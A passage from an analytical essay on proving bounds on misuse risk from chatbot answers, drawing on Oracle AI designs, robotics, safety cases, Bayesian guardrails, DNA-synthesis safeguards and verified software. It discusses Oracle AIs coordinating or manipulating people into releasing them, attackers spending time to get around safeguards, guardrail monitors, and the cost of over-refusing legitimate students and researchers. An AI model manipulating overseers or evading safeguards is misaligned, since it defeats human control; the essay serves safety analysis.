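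The Oracle design is meant to stop an AI from manipulating people into releasing it, so it addresses risks that come from the AI's own goals. In one example, the developers trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They could ask one Oracle for each half of the answer, provided they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise the two Oracles might coordinate on answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Checking the first half doesn't help against a malicious user, because the user still ends up with both halves, which can raise their chance of success by a factor of up to 1,024.

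For the stalled procedure, the chatbot could point to one of four chapters in a standard manual instead of writing an answer. If it always picks one and never refuses, its answer carries two bits, and our attacker's chance stays within 4 percent. For the attacker with a skilled friend, whose unaided chance is 2 percent, the bound is 8 percent, so a guarantee that covers this attacker allows a choice between only two chapters. The right chapter might save the student an evening, but a second question would exceed the limit. The developer would also have to stop people from opening new accounts, which is difficult for a public chatbot.

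Proof checking makes a one-bit answer more useful. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses AI systems that only answer mathematical questions, and warns that their answers might still be hard to verify. A separate proof checker can address this problem. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the software in a drug pump can ever exceed the maximum dose. An AI could write a proof a million lines long, and a small trusted program could check it and output only "proved" or "not proved". If the checker is sound, it won't accept a proof of a false claim, and the hospital receives only one bit, provided the reply always takes the same time. One bit is enough because the hospital already has the software. If it asked the AI to write the software, the reply would again carry thousands of bits.

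## Can known human limits tighten the worst case?

Counting messages requires few facts about people, but it allows answers of only a few bits. To send ordinary text, a developer has to rule out some of what an attacker might do. Engineers in other fields do this without predicting anyone's behavior. They assume a person may do anything within a stated limit, and they justify the limit.

### Walkers, drivers and intruders

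Suppose a small drone has to cross a room where someone is walking. The most cautious plan is to avoid every place the person could reach. If the person walks at up to 1 metre per second, they stay within a circle whose radius grows by 1 metre each second, wherever they are going.

The circle of places a person could reach soon becomes too large to be useful. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone flying at 0.25 metres per second across a space 3.66 metres square. A person in the middle could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds, but the drone needs almost 15 seconds to cross. If it had to avoid everywhere the person could reach in that time, it would never set off. The method works better for the factory robot, because it stops before anyone can get far.

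Fisac and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to where the walker might go. Their model treats people as usually heading straight for a goal, and it represents deviations with the same noisy-choice formula as the quantal response model. The drone continually checks how well the formula fits. When someone moves unexpectedly, the drone lowers the model's confidence level, and the prediction spreads over more of the room.

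They tested this in simulation on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When the walkers went around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with a fixed level of confidence, whether high or low, came closer to the walkers and took longer.

The resulting guarantee is worst-case only for how far the drone can stray from its planned path. For the walker, it accepts a 1 percent chance of collision. The planner also uses the highest risk at any single moment as its estimate for the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. The drone can compensate by replanning as it watches the person, but a chatbot can't watch the reader after it has sent its answer. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes a similar comparison by treating a conversation as a system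 that must stay within a safe set, but notes that such methods have "not yet been systematically applied" to the models behind chatbots.

Self-driving cars need limits on other drivers. In 2017 researchers at the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules based on what other road users might reasonably do. One rule sets the distance to the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v, a simplified version is

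gap = v × reaction time + v² / (2 × own braking) − v² / (2 × hardest braking in front)

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the rear car reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the front car can brake at no more than 8, the gap between them must be 49 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 105 metres. The limit on the front car's braking, which is justified by the grip of tyres on the road, therefore cuts the gap by more than half.

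Other limits in the scheme depend on an agreement about what is reasonable. They are meant to ensure that the self-driving car never causes an accident, though a reckless driver may still hit it. This is sensible for assigning blame on a road, but a misuse guarantee has to cover people who deliberately behave unreasonably.

Nuclear security plans for hostile people using a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and help from insiders. Stronger attackers may exist. In the United States, for example, nuclear power plants don't have to defend against attacks by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. An adversary class can divide responsibility in the same way, as long as someone else actually deals with the people it leaves out.

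Justifying a design basis threat requires judgement, which the people who have to pay for security may influence. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its threat description. The commission had changed a draft after hearing from the industry, so the limits appeared to depend on what companies considered feasible to defend against. An AI developer that chose its own adversary class would have the same conflict of interest.

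### Is there a top speed for learning?

Ideally, a limit on how fast people can learn would be as stable as a limit on how fast they can run. The men's 100-metre record has improved by only about 10% since 1912, so a speed limit set well above the record should hold for a long time. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how quickly a person can master a laboratory procedure, and a better tutor could speed up learning within months.

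Some limits on practice are easier to defend. If each attempt at a stage takes at least three days regardless of skill, someone who makes one attempt at a time can make at most 18 in eight weeks. The developer can derive this limit from the length of the process, without a theory of learning. But an attacker with enough space and equipment could run several attempts at once.

Limiting the number of attempts also doesn't limit the chance of success unless the chance per attempt is limited too, since a single attempt could have a 100 percent chance of succeeding. The university's records of 3,000 students could provide a per-attempt limit for beginners on its course, but not for members of the public, who may learn faster or have better help.

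### Multiplying the limits

Suppose a developer has managed to justify an upper limit for each of five stages in a project: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each limit is the highest chance that anyone in the adversary class has of passing that stage with the chatbot's answer. The product is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.038

This is below 5 percent, so the verifier would release the answer. The limits seem to be enough together, though none is very strict by itself.

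The calculation is sound only if each limit holds for people who have passed every earlier stage. The 0.3 must therefore apply to those who have passed the first four. The eight-week laboratory trial suggests that these people are likely to be more capable or better equipped than most.

If the developer has only a separate limit for each stage, the safe bound on the attacker's overall chance of success is the smallest of those limits, 0.3. For example, the attacker might have a 30 percent chance of finding an adviser who can get them through every stage, and otherwise always fail at the last one. They would then succeed 30 percent of the time without breaking any of the five limits. With a bound of 0.3, the verifier would have to withhold the answer.

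Limits on people who have already passed earlier stages are hard to measure, because few people reach the later stages. If 100 people started and passed at the rates above, about 13 would reach the last stage. If just one of them succeeded, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for that stage would be about 0.32, which is too high to support the 0.3 figure.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this kind of multiplication to estimate harm from cyber attacks. They correctly define each stage's probability as the chance of success given that every earlier stage succeeded. But they use the same probabilities for attackers of different skill, and they acknowledge ignoring correlation between stages. They present their numbers as illustrations. For biological misuse, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

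The 0.038 also covers only one try. Twenty independent tries with that chance give

1 − (1 − 0.038)^20 ≈ 0.54

The result is the same whether one attacker tries twenty times or twenty attackers try once each. To keep the total within 5 percent, the limit per try would have to be about 0.26 percent.

Learning can raise an attacker's total chance of success. An attacker who fails at the last stage may know how to avoid that mistake next time, so the original limits may no longer apply. They may also have kept what they made earlier. If they need to repeat only the last two stages, the limit for each new try is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent, and the limit for succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries is 92 percent. A sound model therefore has to include what carries over from one try to the next.

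### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models the path to a biological disaster as a chain of steps, to estimate who is most likely to cause one. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors are common and very strong ones are rare.

A simplified example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors, each with a 20 percent chance at every step, and one strong actor with a 90 percent chance:

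| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by the strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

With six steps, the strong actor is the main danger even though the weak actors are far more numerous, but with three steps the weak actors become the main danger. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern, in which the most likely culprit in a disaster would be powerful, but weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. An AI that lets people skip steps would therefore change which attackers a guarantee most needs to cover.

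The steps in this model are independent for any one actor but not across the group, because a strong actor is strong at every step. Using the group's average chance therefore underestimates successes. In the example, the average is about 20 percent per step, which predicts 0.065 successes over six steps, while the correct total is about 0.6, nine times as many. The same mistake would make five separately measured limits look much safer than they are.

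Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism would spread outside the laboratory is far harder than the other steps. Montague thinks this requires slow, expensive real-world testing that neither better biotechnology nor AI can replace, and that only well-resourced actors could do it.

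An obstacle like this would be ideal for a proof, because if one unavoidable stage had at most a one-in-a-million chance of success, so would the whole project, however the other stages were related. But Montague derives the difficulty from general arguments about ecosystems, without measuring anyone's chance of success. Attackers might also skip the testing. Montague expects most such attempts to fail, but a bound has to account for any that succeed.

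### A safety case for misuse

The nearest existing practice is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose chatbot, without safeguards, could help people cause serious harm. The developer has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm the chatbot adds below a threshold.

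The example covers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. This profile is like a design basis threat for one kind of attacker. The developer must also argue that the chatbot can't push the risk above the threshold in any other way.

The central idea is to treat safeguards as a delay. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans. An attacker's chance of success after a given amount of work then shifts to a later date:

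p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Here p_open is the chance of success with the unprotected chatbot, and p_safe is the chance with the protected one. Q is how many harmful requests an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get around the safeguards for r requests.

The annual risk in each situation is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. The developer calculates this with the protected chatbot, subtracts the risk with no chatbot, and compares the difference with the threshold.

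Suppose an attacker who works for 100 days with the unprotected chatbot has a 3 percent chance of success, and one who stops earlier has none. If 40 percent of attackers persist that long, the average chance is 1.2 percent. Safeguards that take 60 days to get around raise the required time to 160 days. If only 10 percent persist that long, the average falls to 0.3 percent. If the average without a chatbot is 0.12 percent, the safeguarded chatbot adds 0.18 percentage points, so 50 attempts a year lead to 0.09 extra successes a year.

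The safeguards in this example work because most attackers run out of patience. Nobody measures that patience:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and damage per success | Experts' estimates |
| How long attackers persist | Experts' estimates |
| Chance of success without a chatbot | Experts' estimates |
| Chance of success with the unprotected chatbot | Experts' estimates, using tests of what it can do |
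| Time needed to get around the safeguards | Trials with paid testers, with some expert adjustment |

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say some are false but all can be made conservative. One is that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, and another is that the number of attempts stays fixed.

Using a fixed number of attempts can make uplift look too small, even when the number is correct for the world with the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot attracts new attackers, so there are 50 attempts with it but only 20 without it. The real increase is 50 × 0.3 percent − 20 × 0.12 percent, or about 0.13 successes a year. Using 50 for both cases gives only 0.09, because it exaggerates the risk without the chatbot. A developer could avoid this error by not subtracting that risk at all, but the test would then be much stricter.

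The safety case also relies on judgement to link its parts. Several of its claims rest only on "expert assessment", including that the test requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and inputs are conservative. An outsider can see exactly where these judgements enter, which is better than a general assurance of safety, but a verifier can check only what follows from them.

Ways around safeguards can spread after release, so the testing continues and the developer promises to fix problems within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm.

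Work from 2026 is still largely about method. Ziosi and colleagues describe safety cases for frontier AI as being at an early stage, with little guidance on how to include the results of risk analysis, and ask whether they suit such a fast-changing technology. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that a safety case must cover a system's whole life. Anterola and colleagues come closest to applying the same kind of harm model, but they did not have enough biological evidence.

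### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Experts who disagree about attackers could each supply a different world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest how a system could use several models. It updates the probability of each model as data arrive and, before acting, relies on whichever of the still-plausible models predicts the most harm.

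Suppose four theories about our attacker began with equal probabilities of 25 percent, and data have since changed them:

| Theory | Probability now | Chance of success with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer hardly helps | 60 percent | 1 percent |
| The attacker can use it alone | 30 percent | 3 percent |
| A skilled friend will help | 9 percent | 8 percent |
| The answer replaces the missing skill | 1 percent | 40 percent |

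The weighted average is 2.6 percent, which is within the 5 percent limit. But if the third or fourth theory is true, the attacker's real chance is above the limit.

The method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × the true theory's starting probability

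then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those kept at every point in time. The highest chance of harm that any of them predicts is then a sound upper bound.

To be 95 percent sure, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. With α at 0.012, the fourth theory drops out and the bound is 8 percent. To be 99 percent sure, α has to be below 0.0025, so the fourth theory stays and the bound is 40 percent. The verifier withholds the answer in both cases, although it would have allowed the answer if it had used the average.

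The theorem requires a countable list of theories, which may be infinite, and the true theory must be on it with a starting probability above zero. Since nobody knows which theory is true, a developer has to choose α based on the smallest starting probability the true theory might have. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it usually forces the method to keep less plausible ones.

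Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. The rewards followed one of 1,024 equally likely rules, so being 95 percent sure would require α below about 0.00005. With very low α, the method rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. This happened even though the true rule was one of the 1,024 and the system saw the result of every action.

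To cover misuse, the list would have to include a correct theory of how a person learns from an answer and what they can get from others, and the data would have to distinguish that theory from the alternatives. Student data can't distinguish two theories that agree about everything students do but disagree about what a determined attacker could achieve. Both predict the data equally well, so adding more student records never changes their relative probabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with two theories that differ only over whether a harm occurred or was merely recorded.

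Later work by Bengio and others develops the predictor that such a guardrail would need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a system's answers. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount compared with staying silent.

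This is a form of uplift limit, but it has the same weakness as a limit on the ratio. It counts a rise from one in a million to three in a million about as much as a rise from 50 to 75 percent.

The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The paper excludes deliberate human misuse and adversarial questions. Its guarantee is also relative to what the system can infer from its data, and does not establish that those data are enough to recognise a hazard. An honest predictor would help a verifier, but it could still underestimate an attacker about whom it has little evidence.

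### When does a bound expire?

A bound that is sound today can stop holding as machines improve and skilled help becomes cheaper. In the University of York post *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting the world from justifying confidence that a system is safe. For example, a self-driving car tested in good visibility has to detect when visibility gets worse and assess what that means for safety.

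For the five-stage bound, the developer could monitor the price of outside help, the abilities of new machines and AI models, and the speed of the fastest known learners. Each limit would need a condition that cancels it. For example, the university's record of 40 attempts would no longer be valid as a limit once a student succeeded after 10.

Certificates could also have an end date. If evidence showed that the 3.8 percent bound could grow by at most 5 percent of its value each month, it would stay below 5 percent for about five months, and the certificate would have to expire by then. Without a limit on the growth, even a one-month certificate could be wrong.

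When a certificate expires, the chatbot stops giving new answers, but an attacker could save today's answer and use it next year with better tools. The bound therefore has to cover the whole period in which the answer might be useful, not just the day the chatbot sends it. Expiry works better when an attacker needs continuing help, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because cutting off access can still interrupt the project.

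The developer also has to allow for mistakes that monitoring misses. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)^n formula, an error rate ε of 1 percent per stage gives up to a 4.9 percent chance of at least one mistake in five stages. Adding this to the model's 3.8 percent gives a bound of 8.7 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that ε is at most about 0.24 percent.

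Twenty tries at five stages each make 100 steps, so the chance of a mistake is up to 63 percent. Adding the 54 percent from the model gives a bound above 100 percent, which is vacuous.

It is also unclear how anyone would establish ε for a model of a person. An engineer can test a sensor thousands of times and count its errors. But if a modeler forgets that attackers can hire help, that one mistake affects every case, and past cases in which nobody hired help don't show how likely that mistake is.

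### What caution costs

Every extra allowance makes the verifier withhold more harmless answers. Suppose a chatbot receives many difficult laboratory questions, and the most capable attacker in the class has a true chance of success that is spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent across them. With a perfect model, the verifier would release half the answers under the 5 percent limit. With a model that overestimated every chance eightfold, roughly the ratio of 0.3 to 0.038, it would release only about 6 percent.

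Almost all the people refused would be students and researchers. The Frontier Model Forum warns in a brief on biological misuse that filters may block many legitimate scientific questions, although attackers can sometimes get past them by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations would be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Developers might then ignore the warnings.

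Refusing can also be dangerous, because a hospital laboratory trying to identify an outbreak may need the same advice as an attacker. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that even a filter that stops every unsafe output could create risk by what it excludes. It also proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, better engineering can't remove both kinds of error.

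The best way to reduce what legitimate users lose is to check who the user is, as a university can, and show verified students answers that the public can't see. The Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of access control among possible safeguards, but notes that attackers can use stolen identities and that checks can exclude legitimate users who need anonymity. A guarantee for verified students would also have to cover students who are attackers or who pass answers to attackers.

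## Can a guarantee cover machines and targets instead of people?

A guarantee about a university's chatbot depends on what students do with its answers, even if the university knows who they are. A regulator could instead ask for a proof about a machine that every attacker has to use, or about the system attackers want to target. If the proof holds for every possible user, the chatbot can answer the person with the stalled laboratory procedure without anyone having to know whether they are a student or an attacker.

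Suppose the makers of some machine add a safeguard that stops anyone from using it for a dangerous project. Then

P(success) ≤ P(the safeguard fails) + P(success without a safeguarded machine)

If every route to the dangerous capability goes through a safeguarded machine, the second term is zero. The attacker's patience, money and skilled friend make no difference unless they help defeat the safeguard. The attacker also gains nothing by getting advice from a different AI.

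### A machine that won't make dangerous DNA

DNA synthesis machines make DNA with whatever sequence the user specifies. In Example 4.7 of their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a guaranteed-safe system for screening these sequences. It should reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen, toxic chemical or other harmful substance, and accept sequences that benefit human health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. An AI must then verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound.

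This world model contains no people. But the risk of harmful applications depends on who has the sequence and what else they can do, so the example avoids modeling the user only if the bound covers what anyone could do with the sequence.

Tegmark and Omohundro had already proposed safeguards for DNA synthesis machines in 2023. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that each machine should prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans, and said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Andrew Dickson, another critic of formal verification for AI, objected that biology has nothing like a complete set of rules for a proof to start from. He thought that predicting whether a virus would make people ill would require simulating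 an entire body at the molecular level.

Ammann replied in 2025 that a guarantee doesn't need such a precise prediction. She argued that we can guarantee a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. That means modeling pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of cell surface. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which a sound over-approximation is allowed to do. To let some of them through, she would allow a suspicious sequence if doctors could neutralize its product with a known antibody, and refuse it if no antibody could work. She acknowledged that all this is beyond current capabilities.

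Her logic is right, but she still has to show that this particular test is sound. A toxin can do harm without infecting anyone, and Example 4.7 covers toxic substances too. The protein model must also never clear a dangerous pair. Ammann would test every sequence that someone could reach from the machine's product by ordinary bench work. To define that set, someone has to specify what people can do at a bench, which this approach was meant to avoid.

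Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never wanted machines to work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the machine would make only those with a valid signature. If nobody can tell whether a sequence is safe, he thinks the board should refuse it, because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to make it.

The critics make a strong case against treating Example 4.7 as a precise prediction, but their objection doesn't apply to a machine that only checks signatures. Existing methods could prove that such a machine follows the board's decisions, but the proof wouldn't cover the decisions themselves. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it.

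An approved list would also slow down research. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^300, or about 10^180, possible sequences of 300 letters, and almost any new design would be missing from the list and need review. If each review took an hour, a laboratory that tried 200 new designs a week would need five full-time reviewers.

The machine's owner might also try to modify it. Omohundro wants hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys the machine needs to work. He acknowledges that a proof that this works would need a model of the physical device and would hold only against a stated class of adversary. As with a design basis threat, someone has to decide which tools and skills to plan for. That is a much narrower question than what a person could learn in a year, and engineers can test their answer by paying people to attack the device.

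Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA now compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but practice varies between companies and countries. Unlike a list of approved sequences, this screening lets most research through, but it can miss dangers that nobody has catalogued. It also doesn't cover people who own a machine that makes DNA, and Omohundro complained that suppliers were selling these machines with no controls on what they make. Screening can make an attacker's work harder, but nobody can derive a proven limit from it.

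### An attacker who can send anything

Computer scientists have been proving things about attackers of unknown skill since the early 1980s, when Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls an entire network. The Dolev-Yao attacker can read, block, copy and alter every message, and send new ones. They can also derive new messages from those they have, using fixed rules such as these:

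- anyone with a message and a key can encrypt the message
- anyone with an encrypted message and the right key can read it
- anyone can join messages together or split them apart

Nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. The attacker chooses each step nondeterministically from a short, exact list. The verifier has to consider every sequence of these steps, and a secret is safe if no sequence reveals it.

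Suppose a hospital drug pump gives a dose only when it receives a command with a digital seal, which can't be made without a secret key. The Dolev-Yao attacker can't forge the seal but can record a genuine command and send it again ten times. The proof that the pump is safe therefore fails, and the designer can use the failed proof to find and fix the flaw without estimating how clever the attacker is. The fix is to have the pump issue a fresh random number before each dose and accept only a sealed command that contains that number, so a recorded command no longer works.

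Proofs about a program's code can allow even more freedom. Ammann's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects suggests verifying the software through which administrators log in to servers, against a remote attacker who "sends arbitrary bytes". A message of 1,000 bytes can have 256^1,000 different contents, or about 10^2,408, so nobody could test them all. A proof can cover them in two steps. Let Safe be a set of program states in which no intruder has access, and show that

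1. the program starts in Safe
2. from any state in Safe, any possible byte leads to another state in Safe.

So no sequence of bytes, however long or ingenious, leads out of Safe. An attacker's skill doesn't help here, because there are no harmful inputs to find.

The same argument fails in a laboratory. Let Safe be the states in which the attacker has no dangerous capability. If the capability is physically possible, some sequence of actions leads out of Safe, so the argument's second step is false. Nobody can fix this by changing how nature responds to an experiment, as a programmer can change how a program responds to a byte. The proof would have to rely on the attacker being unable to find or carry out those actions, which depends on the attacker's skill.

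A participant in the debate over Dickson's essay made a similar distinction about software. Proving that a program resists attack is feasible because its designers know its code and how it should behave. It is far harder to prove that the program can't harm any other system, because the harm might depend on an unknown flaw in someone else's program, and vetting a chatbot's answer is more like this second problem.

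### Verified software in practice

The best-known demonstration is HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how it produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a manned helicopter. One verified component was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access.

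Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and Ammann notes in her programme thesis that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with size.

AI is reducing the work that formal verification takes. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which Ammann cites in the call, general-purpose models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In a four-week project described in UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. It found no new flaws. When it tried older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, as they should. The project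 didn't cover the whole app.

ARIA has turned its programme towards cybersecurity and is now spending £22 million on eight such projects. According to Ammann's programme page, the projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set out eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and verifying, one for an independent team to attack the result and one for review. The attackers can watch the work throughout.

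A successful attack on software that comes with a proof can reveal that the specification left something out or that an assumption was false. In Example 4.6, Dalrymple and colleagues propose having an AI work out what an old program was meant to do and then write a verified replacement. If the AI mistook an old flaw for an intended feature, it could prove that the new program reproduces the flaw. They would have the people who rely on the software help write the specification, which should catch some of these mistakes.

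Here too, the world model includes a list of what an attacker can and can't do. Another project suggested in the call is a system that decides which devices may connect to a private network. The proof allows for an attacker who has taken over one legitimate device, but it assumes that whoever issues the devices' identities is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who bribes that person.

### When a hard problem gets easier

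The Dolev-Yao rules also take it for granted that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. Cryptographers usually support this with a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a certain mathematical problem:

P(an attacker breaks the system) ≤ P(someone with similar computing power solves the problem) + a small error

A cryptographic guarantee covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, whatever their training or motives. But nobody has proved that the problems behind widely used cryptography are hard. People believe they are hard because experts have tried for decades to solve them efficiently and failed.

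On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

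Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can try 10^18 keys a second and there are 2^128 possible keys. Their chance of finding the right one in ten years is about one in a trillion. If someone discovers a mathematical shortcut that cuts the work to 2^80 tries, the attacker needs only two weeks. The attacker has the same computers and the program still meets its specification, but the bound on the attacker's chance of success no longer rules anything out.

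According to the joint statement, the weaknesses have always existed. Any guarantee that relied on the affected mathematics was therefore weaker than it looked, starting from the day it was issued, and monitoring attackers' skills wouldn't have revealed this.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to newer, post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. These standards use different mathematics, designed to withstand quantum computers as well, and the weaknesses don't affect them. But they also rely on assumptions that someone may overturn. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The result didn't affect any system in use.

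Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme. For subtler results, a machine-checked proof helps, but it is very sensitive to the theorem's wording, which often takes a human expert to check. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also argues that unless AI undermines all the hard problems, this is the ideal time for it to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is already replacing its cryptographic algorithms.

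Cryptographers can test their assumptions by publishing an algorithm and inviting everyone to attack it, and they gain some confidence each year it survives. A developer can't test a claim about what a determined attacker could achieve in a laboratory this way, because a successful attack would create the danger the claim was meant to rule out.

### Old machines and human targets

Safeguards on new machines don't change the ones people already own. Suppose an attacker has a 40 percent chance of getting access to an old synthesis machine and a 5 percent chance of success if they do. Their chance by that route is 2 percent, even if every new machine has a perfect safeguard. Replacing 95 percent of the old machines might hardly lower this figure, because the attacker needs only one. Some routes to harm may not involve making DNA. To bound the second term in the formula at the start, a regulator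 has to know what attackers can get and what they can do with it. Omohundro expects the move to provably safe technology to be very difficult, possibly with loss of life.

Software has the same problem with old systems, and many attacks don't exploit faulty code. Ammann's call excludes attacks that rely on tricking people, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks, such as those from a chip's power use. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of cyberattack costs. Even if verification eliminated that share, 60 to 70 percent of the costs would remain, and more if attackers changed their methods.

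When the target is a person, there may be no code to verify. A bank can prove that its software moves money only when the account holder approves the payment, but the proof still holds if a fraudster talks the account holder into approving it. The bank can limit the damage without modeling either of them. If the software enforces a limit of £500 a day, even a very persuasive fraudster can't take more than that from the account, though a customer who needs to pay a deposit on a house will have to wait. But if a chatbot helps someone talk a victim into trusting a false cure or cutting off their family, there is no payment system between the message and the harm to limit.
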